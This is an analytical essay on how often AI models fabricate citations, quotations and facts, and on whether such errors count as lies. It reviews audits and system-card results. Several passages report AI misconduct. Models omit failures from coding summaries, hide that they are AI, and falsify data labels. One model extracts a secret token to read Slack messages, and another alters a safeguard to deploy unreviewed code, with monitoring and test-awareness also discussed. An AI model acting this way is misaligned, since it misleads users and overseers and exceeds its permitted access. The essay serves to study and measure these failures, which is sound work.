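Indifference would be harder to distinguish from lying. A model that invented sentences even when the file contained a suitable one would look indifferent, because a liar has no reason to invent a sentence when a real one would do. But an indifferent model might also copy the real sentence if copying were easier. If a model invented less when it expected the user to check, that would not be decisive either, because Frankfurt allowed that a bullshitter pays attention to facts when they help him get away with what he says.

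Only evidence about what the model represents while it writes the quotation could settle the remaining cases. A model that meets the definition of lying is lying even if it would have written the same words had they been real. Frankfurt's original description fits better if nothing inside the model marks the words as real or invented, and it would have supplied them just as readily whatever the source contained.

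## How often models invent citations in controlled tests

Researchers can measure how often a model invents citations by asking it for references and looking up every one. In an early test in 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55 percent of GPT-3.5's citations and 18 percent of GPT-4's were fabricated. Audits published in 2026 cover many more models, but their rates range from 3 to 98 percent, partly because the researchers asked for different things and counted different errors.

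### References from memory

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models without web search. Most were the smaller, cheaper members of their families, and the test left out systems such as o3 and Claude Opus. The prompts covered 101 topics in four fields, from fatigue in welded steel joints to CRISPR gene editing. For each topic, the study asked each model three times for the most influential papers and three times for the most significant advances of 2020 to 2025. Each model had to cite only papers it was confident existed but also list at least eight, so a model confident of fewer than eight could not follow both instructions.

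Naser searched three scholarly databases for each reference and scored the best match out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. A reference with the right title and year but entirely wrong authors would score 80, and one with only the title right would score 60. Naser counted references scoring below 80 as hallucinated in the main results, and only those below 65 in a second set of results.

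| Model | Citations | Hallucinated (below 80) | Hallucinated (below 65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
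| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| All ten | 69,557 | 41.7% | 17.4% |

The lower threshold probably gives the better estimate of the share of cited works that do not exist. Naser had another model search the web for a sample of the references. It judged real 71 of the 75 references that had scored between 65 and 79, but only 8 of 75 from the hallucinated group. Only about 2.5 percent of all the citations resembled no indexed work, and Naser infers that models mostly distort real references and seldom invent them. That may be right, but an invented title made of a field's stock phrases will also resemble some real title.

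Under the stricter rule, models failed on 27 percent of references in language processing and AI, 39 percent in biomedicine, 42 percent in climate and environmental science and 50 percent in structural engineering. Naser suggests that training data contain more AI research because much of it is free online, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals.

Every model invented a larger share of its citations when asked for recent papers. The overall rate was 74 percent for those prompts, against 55 percent for prompts about influential older papers. Naser does not explain why both figures are higher than the rate of 42 percent for all prompts. That rate may include prompts that only asked the model to pick five papers from a list. If so, the table understates how often these models invent references from memory. It would also make the two GPT-5 models look better than they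 should, because they gave less than half as many citations as most of the others, so picks from the lists could make up more of their total.

Naser also found no invented citations in 3,030 answers to ordinary questions, but the prompts included an instruction not to cite any papers. The result shows only that the models followed this instruction, so it doesn't support Naser's conclusion that models invent citations only when someone asks for them.

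### Web addresses from models that search

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that models with a search tool gave as sources. They began with ten systems' existing answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Eight of the systems were models with web search, and two were deep research agents, which search repeatedly, read what they find and write a long report.

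The researchers' software requested each page. If a page did not load, the software looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. It counted an address with a saved copy as stale, meaning that the page had once existed, and an address without one as hallucinated. It set aside addresses that blocked its requests, because most of those pages exist.

| System | Addresses | Did not load | Hallucinated |
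|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

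The abstract gives 53,090 addresses for this part of the study, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. The archive does not hold every page, so some of the "hallucinated" addresses may have led to real pages.

Gemini's deep research reports contained 113 addresses on average, so at this rate about 15 in each report would be invented. OpenAI's agent averaged 41 addresses, of which one or two would be invented. Long reports can therefore be more reliable than Gemini's. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may restrict its agent to addresses it has visited, but they could not check this.

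Four of the OpenAI models had no stale addresses. A model that copies addresses from a search index should occasionally pick up a page that has since disappeared, so the models probably invented the dead links. This inference rests on only about 20 to 35 dead links per model.

In the second part of the study, the researchers asked three newer models 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields and collected 168,021 web addresses. The share that did not load was 9.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5 percent for GPT-5.1 and 4.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across fields, the share ranged from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology. Claude's results varied most, from 4.0 percent in mathematics to 17.4 percent in healthcare and medicine. All these figures include links that once worked, so the rates of invention are lower.

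Models with search still invent addresses, but this study cannot show how much search helps, because the researchers did not run the same models without it. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, with and without search, and found that search made no consistent difference. However, they turned on search together with an instruction to reason step by step, so they could not separate the effects of the two.

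Models invent far fewer citations when they are shown the records they can cite. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose references from a set of papers they were given. In the first round, at most 1.2 percent of any model's citations matched none of those papers. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate was 0.36 percent, compared with 57 percent in Naser's stricter count.

### Models released in 2026

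*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, from September 2026, covers the newest models in any of these audits of references that models give from memory. The latest of those models was released in May 2026, and there seem to be no published audits of this kind for models released since then.

The researchers took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it without web search. They looked up every title in four indexes and reviewed the possible matches by hand. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4 percent named a paper that none of the indexes contained. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3 percent.

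Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest share of responses with a fabricated reference, 10.2 percent, but it declined 52.1 percent of the requests. When it did give a reference, it fabricated 21.3 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom declined and fabricated a reference in 13.0 percent of its responses. Out of a hundred requests, Opus 4.8 would name about 38 real papers and 10 invented ones, and Sonnet 4.5 at least 84 real and 13 invented. A reference from Sonnet was therefore more likely to be real, even though Opus fabricated less often overall.

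The other models rarely abstained. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9 percent of requests, and the rest each declined fewer than 3 percent. Mistral's small Ministral 3B was at the opposite extreme from Opus 4.8, fabricating 98.4 percent of its references. The open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fabricated 33.6 percent, a lower rate than 10 of the 15 proprietary models.

### Why the rates differ so much

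The same model can do well in one audit and badly in another. Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of their 13 models, with 14 percent of its references invalid, while Llama 4 Maverick had 46 percent. In Naser's stricter count the two models were close, at 29 and 34 percent, and in the looser count Llama did slightly better. GPT-5 had 51 percent invalid references in Xu's study, yet the smaller GPT-5-mini ranked first in Naser's.

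Models invent more references on obscure subjects, which explains part of the variation. Naser cites a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6 percent of its references on major depression but 28 to 29 percent on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. In *GhostCite*, the average rate across all models ranged from 29 percent in computational linguistics to 80 percent in digital libraries. The rate also rose with the publication year that the model gave, from 28 percent for 2000 to 99 percent for 2025, which the models' training data can have covered only partly. None of the three audits of references from memory covers history, the subject of the student's essay on Victorian libraries, but the rate there may also be high. An older study that Rao and colleagues mention found that models hallucinated 89 percent of the DOIs they supplied in the humanities,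 compared with 29 percent in the natural sciences.

Some audits are hard by design. Of the 69 biomedical passages, 50 came from published papers in which the missing reference had been fabricated. There may be no real paper that fits those passages well, although the models were allowed to name any relevant one.

When Xu and colleagues asked for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time, the larger requests did not consistently produce a higher rate of invented references. Requiring a set number could still raise the rate, because a model that recalls only six references when asked for ten has to invent four, repeat itself or give fewer than requested. Either this pressure matters less than it seems to, or ten is already too many for some topics. Models also invent citations when they are allowed to say they don't know. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested models on Saudi data protection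 law and the European Union's GDPR, and always let them answer that they were unsure or that no such article existed. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B still had a fabrication rate of 24 percent.

Databases also miss real works. Xu and colleagues checked 400 supposedly invalid references by hand and found that 8 were real. Most of these had been flagged because they were poorly indexed or were not papers. An error of 2 percent hardly matters when half of the references are bad, but mistaken flags are a much bigger problem in published conference papers, where nearly all references are good. The same software flagged 2,530 references in those papers, and more than half turned out to be real. Rates for a model that rarely invents references therefore need much more checking by hand than rates for one that often does.

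The largest differences come from how tests count partial errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated 13.0 percent of its biomedical references, but only 19.9 percent of its responses were correct in every field. It usually found a real paper, gave the right first author and made up the other authors. Its error rate could accurately be reported as 13 percent or 80 percent, depending on whether partial errors count. *GhostCite* checks only titles, not authors. The legal test counts both nonexistent article numbers and citations of the wrong article of a real law as fabrications.

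### Detecting and correcting bad references

Rao and colleagues turned their method into a tool called urlhealth, which tests whether a web address works and whether the archive has a copy. They gave it to three models answering 435 of the experts' questions, so that the models could check their sources and replace the bad ones. The share of broken addresses fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

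These final figures are somewhat too low, because the tool could not classify 10 to 20 percent of the addresses. The researchers opened 600 of the unclassified ones in a real browser and found that 11 percent were dead. If that rate holds for GPT-5.1, another 2 percent or so of its addresses were dead. The improvement is still large, but it depends on the model. GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, in one case through 14 rounds of correction, and 7.5 percent of its final addresses did not work.

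urlhealth checks only whether a page exists. If a model replaced an invented address with a live page that does not support the claim, the tool would not detect the problem.

Repeating a prompt can help identify invented references without a database. Naser found that references a model gave in only one of three attempts were real 29 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for those it gave at least twice. Agreement between models was an even better sign. References given by three or more models were real 96 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for those given by only one. Here too, the lists of papers included in some prompts may have inflated the figures, since models choosing from the same list will naturally give the same references.

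Models are poor at judging whether a reference is genuine. Xu and colleagues gave each of their 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references, with search turned on. On average, the models classified 38 percent correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could tell if the cited page of a legal authority supported a given point. When models accepted a bad citation, they wrote that the page "expressly states" the point, or something similar, about two-thirds of the time. Some of the passages quoted the authority word for word, so an ordinary text search could have checked the quotation. In 92 percent of the hard cases of this kind that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the quoted words were not on the page.

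Specialised checkers combine several databases, but they also flag some real references as invented. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), the leading machine-learning conference ICLR automatically checked its 2026 submissions, rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations and reported a significant rate of false positives. Developers can compare checkers using *HALLMARK*'s set of 2,526 references, which contains 14 kinds of planted or real error.

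### Tests of quotations

Far fewer studies count false quotations, and most of them give the model the source text. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections of American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and asked 222 medical questions. The models had to support each claim with an exact quotation. A program then searched the cited section for the quotation, allowing for formatting differences and words replaced by an ellipsis.

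All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations matched, as did all 682 from Gemini 3.8 Flash. The match rate was 99.1 percent for Kimi K3 and 97.4 percent for GPT-5.4, but much lower for two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 (69.0 percent) and GPT-4.1 mini (66.2 percent). Changing a single word was enough to make a quotation fail, so a failed quotation was not necessarily invented.

Accurate quotations often failed to fully support the claims they were attached to. Opus 5's quotations fully supported only 37.1 percent of its claims. In one answer, it wrote that a patient should take low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, and the quotation mentioned the aspirin but not the 12 weeks. When another model searched the sections Opus had read and added the missing evidence it found, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1 percent, so most of the failures came from badly chosen quotations rather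 than invented facts.

The wording of a request may strongly affect how accurately models quote. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes a small test in which models picked out parents' concerns from ten interview transcripts. The instructions asked for the parents' own words but did not explicitly require exact quotations. Only 46.9 percent of GPT-5.4's quotations appeared word for word in the transcripts, or 59.4 percent ignoring punctuation. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 95.0 percent under the same instructions.

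Journalists have tested quotations in conditions closer to ordinary use. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had staff at 22 public broadcasters put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12 percent had a significant problem with the quotation. The figure was 20 percent for Gemini and 4 percent for Copilot, which quoted least. In an earlier BBC test, which Nieman Lab reported in February 2025, 13 percent of quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or absent from the article.

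The 12 percent covers several kinds of error. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity attributed to the city council a sentence that the EBU and BBC evaluators could not find anywhere. In the same answer, it changed "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" in a quotation from a union leader. ChatGPT attributed a minister's real words to President Zelensky. The study does not give separate rates for invented, altered and misattributed quotations.

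The dispute started with requests for exact words from a text that the model cannot read or has to recall from memory. No published study seems to measure how often models invent the wording in such cases. Zhang and colleagues wrote their questions to be answerable from the guidelines, and they warn that models could do worse when the evidence is missing. Rao and colleagues noticed invented quotations on cited pages but left them for a separate study.

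## Whether most responses contain a lie

Some users claim that current models lie in most of their responses, which is a stronger accusation than saying that models sometimes invent things. The claim has no clear author. The critic with the scanned magazine article came close to making it when he wrote that his models lied to him every day, but a lie every day is possible even if most responses contain none. If he reads 50 responses a day and each is equally likely to contain a lie, a rate of about 6 percent is enough for him to meet at least one lie on 95 days out of 100.

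Other statements are about majorities of something narrower than all responses. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt reported cheating well over half the time on some kinds of very hard tasks. Anthropic found that earlier Claude models wrote dishonest summaries more than half the time in one test. A news story gave GPT-5.5 a "hallucination rate" of 86 percent. Dropping the qualifications from these findings leads to the claim that most responses contain a lie.

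### Errors in everyday ChatGPT answers

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from August 2025, when OpenAI published error rates for four models on the kind of conversations users have with ChatGPT, with web browsing turned on. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Responses with any error, if errors are independent |
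|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |

o3's average response contained 7.7 correct claims, which were 87.3 percent of the total, so it made about 8.8 claims per response. If each claim had an independent 12.7 percent chance of being wrong, about 30 percent of responses (0.873^8.8) would have no errors and the other 70 percent would have at least one. One could therefore say, from the same data, that o3 gets about seven claims in eight right, that about one response in five has a major error, or that most responses have some error.

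The 70 percent figure is probably too high. Errors tend to cluster, because some topics are harder than others and one wrong date can lead to several wrong claims. A hundred o3 responses would contain about 112 wrong claims, but if each affected response had four of them, only 28 responses would be affected. Responses also differ in length, which lowers the figure further. The true share cannot be below 22 percent, because that many responses had a major error. It is therefore uncertain whether most of o3's responses contained an error.

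If OpenAI calculated its percentages by pooling all the claims, most gpt-5-thinking responses contained no wrong claim, however the wrong claims were distributed. A hundred responses would contain about 34 wrong claims, so at most about 34 responses could contain any.

Most of these errors could be mistakes rather than lies. A model that browses can repeat an error from a web page, misread a table or rely on an outdated price. A count of factual errors may also miss some lies. For example, o3 falsely claimed to have telephoned a café, and a check against published sources might not cover a claim about the model's own actions. The count would also miss a statement that the model represents as false but that happens to be true. These missed lies would have to be very common for most of gpt-5-thinking's responses to contain a lie.

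More recent figures are harder to apply to everyday use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports hallucinations on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors on them than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because OpenAI chose conversations where a model had already made errors, it expects error rates on them to be much higher than in production. The figures are therefore useful for comparing the two models, but not for estimating how many ordinary answers contain an error.

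### What a hallucination rate of 86 percent means

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports the 86 percent figure for GPT-5.5, along with lower rates of 50 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. False answers made up 37 percent of GPT-5.5's total, though the 86 percent figure is easy to mistake for that share.

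The rate comes from AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The researchers wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and tried them on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard enough. The model has no search tool and is told to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than giving a wrong answer.

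Another model then sorts each answer into one of four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three main scores are:

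accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model did not answer fully correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or an admission that it didn't know. The share of all answers that were wrong is therefore the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model did not get right. GPT-5.5 got 57 percent right and had a hallucination rate of 86 percent, so 37 percent of its answers were wrong (0.86 × 0.43). At the same hallucination rate, 39 percent of answers would be wrong if accuracy were 55 percent, and 69 percent if accuracy were 20 percent.

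The same calculation for several models gives these results:

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 88% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | about 57% | 12% |

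None of these models gave wrong answers to most of the questions, although all but two have hallucination rates above 60 percent. The figures for Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that removed questions most models had come to answer correctly. It gives the model an accuracy of 79 percent and a net score of 67, so about 12 percent of answers must have been wrong, which is more than half of the 21 percent that were not fully correct. A model can therefore have a hallucination rate above 50 percent when only about one answer in eight is false.

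Even writers who follow the field closely have confused the two. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54 percent and a hallucination rate of 88 percent, which by that definition would add up to 142 percent of the questions. Under the correct definition, about 40 percent of the answers were wrong. Subtracting that from 54 gives roughly 13 or 14, consistent with the article's index score of 13.

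A low hallucination rate can also be misleading. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Its index would also be zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. On the current version of the benchmark, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest hallucination rates, at 8 percent. Claude Fable 5 led the benchmark in accuracy and overall index when Anthropic released it, but ranked 15th for avoiding hallucination, according to *Behold Mythos!*.

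When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) announced that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. The claim is true, but it leaves out the questions that models declined to answer. GPT-5 answered 49 percent of the questions wrong and 39 percent right, so its wrong answers outnumbered its right ones but were not a majority of its responses. The questions were also much harder than most of what people ask a chatbot.

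Nor do the scores distinguish errors from lies, since a sincere mistake and a knowing guess both count as one incorrect answer.

### Flags in simulated coding work

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI estimated how often the model would misbehave in everyday coding. It used 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it removed the last turn of the conversation and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol generate a new one, while a language model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitoring system then read each model's chain of thought and rated the severity of its behaviour from 0 to 4.

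The less serious flags, at severity 1 or 2, appeared on 13.62 percent of Astra's tasks and 19.46 percent of Sol's. Misbehaviour at this level often consists of overstating confidence or success, the same faults that Greenblatt described. But OpenAI tracks eleven categories of misbehaviour, including searching for login credentials, sending data where it should not go, and reward hacking, so the 13.62 percent does not measure how often Astra made false statements or lied. Astra was flagged less often than Sol for deception and concealed uncertainty, but more often for credential searching.

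Serious flags were much rarer. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063 percent of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135 percent), with none at severity 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. The four examples OpenAI published all concern unauthorised actions, not false reports. In one, Astra extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it altered a safeguard so that it could deploy unreviewed code.

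Even if every flag marked a lie, about six tasks in seven would contain no lie. The monitor could have missed some cases, and OpenAI gives reasons to suspect that it did. Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its chain of thought, which the monitor relied on. Its reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol, so it may have behaved better than it would in real work. But the monitor would have had to miss nearly three cases in four for more than half of the tasks to involve misbehaviour.

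The simulation was fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked a model to pick out the real session from a pair, the model chose the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, not far from the 50 percent expected if the two were indistinguishable. But the tasks came from OpenAI's employees, and OpenAI regards the results mainly as a guide to risks inside the company. They are weak evidence of what happens when people ask a chatbot for quotations.

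### Tests built to provoke misreporting

Most responses can contain a lie in tests that strongly tempt a model to misreport. Anthropic ran one such test for its June 2026 system card, using coding sessions from earlier training runs in which tests had failed, requested features were missing, or the model had made design decisions without approval. Anthropic chose sessions in which the original model had gone on to mislead the user.

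Anthropic then gave each session to the model under test as if that model had done the work, and asked for a status report or a description of the change. Some requests were neutral, while others began by congratulating the model on a great job. Anthropic counted a summary as dishonest if it didn't mention the failures unprompted.

Anthropic's text states only that previous Claude models were dishonest more than half the time and that the newest ones did much better. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) gives the values from the company's chart:

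| Model | Dishonest summaries |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 6.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% |

The difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 probably means little, because they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. But the fall from 65.2 percent is far too large to dismiss.

The 65.2 percent rate comes from sessions that had already led a model to mislead someone. Each contained a failure that the model should have reported, so the rate doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.6 misled programmers in normal use. If one coding session in ten ended with such a failure and Sonnet 4.6 concealed 65.2 percent of them, about 6.5 percent of all its summaries would be dishonest. Even that might be too high, because the test sessions were especially likely to elicit dishonesty. But they were also shorter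 than real sessions with similar failures, which could make the estimate too low. Anthropic believes that the ranking of models on this test predicts their behaviour in production, which is a weaker claim than saying the percentages do.

A dishonest summary in this sense need not contain a lie either, because it may only leave out a failed test. Claiming that all the tests passed would be a lie if the model represented that claim as false. Anthropic's rate counts both kinds of summary. The company also acknowledges that there is no sharp line between ignoring a mistake and failing to notice it.

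In another of Anthropic's tests, one model concealed that it was an AI in most of its responses. The business deploying the model had instructed it to play a human professional and stay in character. The user then asked indirectly whether it was human, for example by requesting its professional credentials or a meeting in person. Claude Opus 4.7 disclosed that it was an AI 48 percent of the time, and Mythos 5 did so 58 percent of the time. On an older set of scenarios, where users mostly asked directly, Mythos 5 was truthful in 99 percent of cases. The failures are serious for a user who needs to know they are talking to an AI, but the models had been told to pretend.

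A closer parallel to the critic's unreadable PDF is a set of 500 prompts that refer to something missing, such as an attachment that wasn't included or an earlier conversation that never took place. Mythos 5 went along with the mistake and invented a response 18 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6 percent for Mythos Preview. Another 500 prompts asked the model to run code or read a file without giving it a tool to do so, and in 13 percent of cases Mythos 5 led users to believe it had used one. These rates are high enough to matter to anyone who works with documents, but they are well below half, even on prompts that all make invention tempting.

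A test called MASK comes closer to measuring lying in the strict sense. It establishes what a model believes about a question, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure from a user or an instruction. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on an earlier Anthropic system card, gives honesty rates of 95.4 percent for Mythos Preview, 90.3 percent for Opus 4.6 and 89.1 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 was therefore not honest in about 11 percent of these prompts, although it left failures out of most of its coding summaries. The two tests use different material, but the gap suggests that this model withheld bad news much more readily than it contradicted its beliefs.

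Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found a higher rate of outright falsification in GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs of Apollo's simulated research task on the welfare of AI systems. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, and sometimes repeated its false claims to a human when asked follow-up questions. Apollo warned against reading much into Astra's low rate, because the model often recognised that it was being tested. Astra also did much better than Sol on deliberately difficult cases in OpenAI's own tests of misleading coding reports and broken search tools.

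### Ordinary questions and hard tasks

Whether most ordinary responses contain an error depends on the model and the request. In the 2025 traffic figures, most gpt-5-thinking responses contained no error, while most o3 responses may have contained at least one. Even fairly good models are likely to make an error when asked for references from memory. If each reference has a 9.3 percent chance of being invented, the lowest rate in Naser's looser count, a list of eight has about a 54 percent chance of including at least one invented reference, assuming the errors are independent.

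The claim that most ordinary responses contain a lie has no good support. Even under the assumption that put errors in 70 percent of o3's responses, about six in ten of its wrong claims would have to be lies for most responses to contain one, and nobody has shown a rate close to that. For gpt-5-thinking, most responses would not contain a lie even if every wrong claim were one.

On hard tasks, the claim that most responses contain a lie is partly right if "lie" means a misleading report. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left out failures in most of the sessions chosen to tempt them to, and Greenblatt saw frequent cheating on his hardest projects. Anthropic's newer models left out failures in at most 6 percent of those sessions, so the result no longer holds for the best models on the same test. It is unknown how many of the older models' misleading summaries included a statement that the model represented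 as false.

A model that often lies on hard tasks may still be honest elsewhere. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes training several mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning. This usually affected their other behaviour in almost the same way as training on true reasoning. Even when the false statements contradicted what a model knew, the training made it only slightly more dishonest on unrelated matters. An older model could therefore have given mostly misleading reports to a programmer who set it one nearly impossible task after another, but rarely misled someone who asked it everyday questions.

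## Whether a model knows that its quotation is invented

When the student discovers that the historian never wrote the sentence about pubs, she may wonder whether the chatbot knew. That could mean three things. The network may contain information that distinguishes the invented sentence from a genuine one, whether or not anything uses it. The model may be able to report the invention when asked. Or the model may have been using the information while it wrote the quotation. The quotation can be a lie only in the third case. Garriga-Alonso's view that models know "on reflection, but not as they're doing it" amounts to saying that they can report the invention but don't use the information while writing.

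### Asking for the authors again

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) adapted the police technique of questioning witnesses separately and comparing their stories. They asked six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, then searched the web for the exact titles. Of GPT-4's 1,000 titles, 46.8 percent did not exist. In three new sessions, they asked the model that had listed each title who wrote the work. A model that remembers a reference should name the same authors every time, while one that made up the title will probably make up the authors too.

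The model then estimated how much each pair of author lists overlapped, and the reference's score was the average of the three estimates. The first two rows of the table below are made up, and the third uses author lists printed in the paper.

| Title | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Overlap of each pair | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well remembered | Lopez, Chen | Lopez, Chen | Lopez, Chen | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% |
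| Half remembered | Lopez, Chen | Lopez, Chen | Lopez, Patel | 100%, 50%, 50% | 67% |
| "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" | Braverman, Garg, Pankratov, Weinstein | Gelles, Moitra, Sahai | Rao, Yehudayoff | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% |

On the author test, GPT-4 scored a randomly chosen real reference higher than a randomly chosen invented one about 88 percent of the time (an AUC of 0.878, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect). Asking GPT-4 directly whether each work existed did about as well (0.887), so it could identify many of its inventions when asked. With ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, the author test worked better than direct questions. Neither method worked well on GPT-3 or the smaller Llama models.

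The author test fails when an invented title suggests an obvious author. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, when asked who wrote it, all three times named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The test can also fail on a real work if the model recognises the title but never learned who wrote it.

Inconsistent answers show that the model has no stable memory of the authors, but the inconsistency is visible only to someone who compares sessions, because each session contains a single list. The test is therefore good evidence that the network contains information about which references are real, but weak evidence that the model detected the problem while writing. The later *GhostCite* tests showed that direct questions don't always work either, although the models in those tests were not judging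 references they had just produced.

A user could test a quotation similarly by giving the model its opening words in several new sessions and asking for the rest. Different endings would suggest that the model invented the quotation, but identical endings would be less conclusive because the model may have memorised a popular misquotation.

### Recognising a familiar name

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of what happens inside Claude when someone asks it for a fact. The researchers identified features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how they affect one another. Claude declines to answer by default, because a circuit that is normally on leads it to say that it doesn't have enough information. The circuit stays on for an unfamiliar name such as "Michael Batkin", but when the question is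 about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature switches it off and Claude answers.

To check that these features control the behaviour, the researchers artificially turned on the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin. Claude then quite consistently answered that he plays chess. The same failure can occur without intervention when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The known-name feature suppresses the refusal, and Claude makes up a plausible answer.

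*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had already found internal signals of whether a model recognises an athlete or a film. It identified these signals in a base model and showed that they also affect refusals in the chat version. Chat training therefore seems to have repurposed an existing mechanism.

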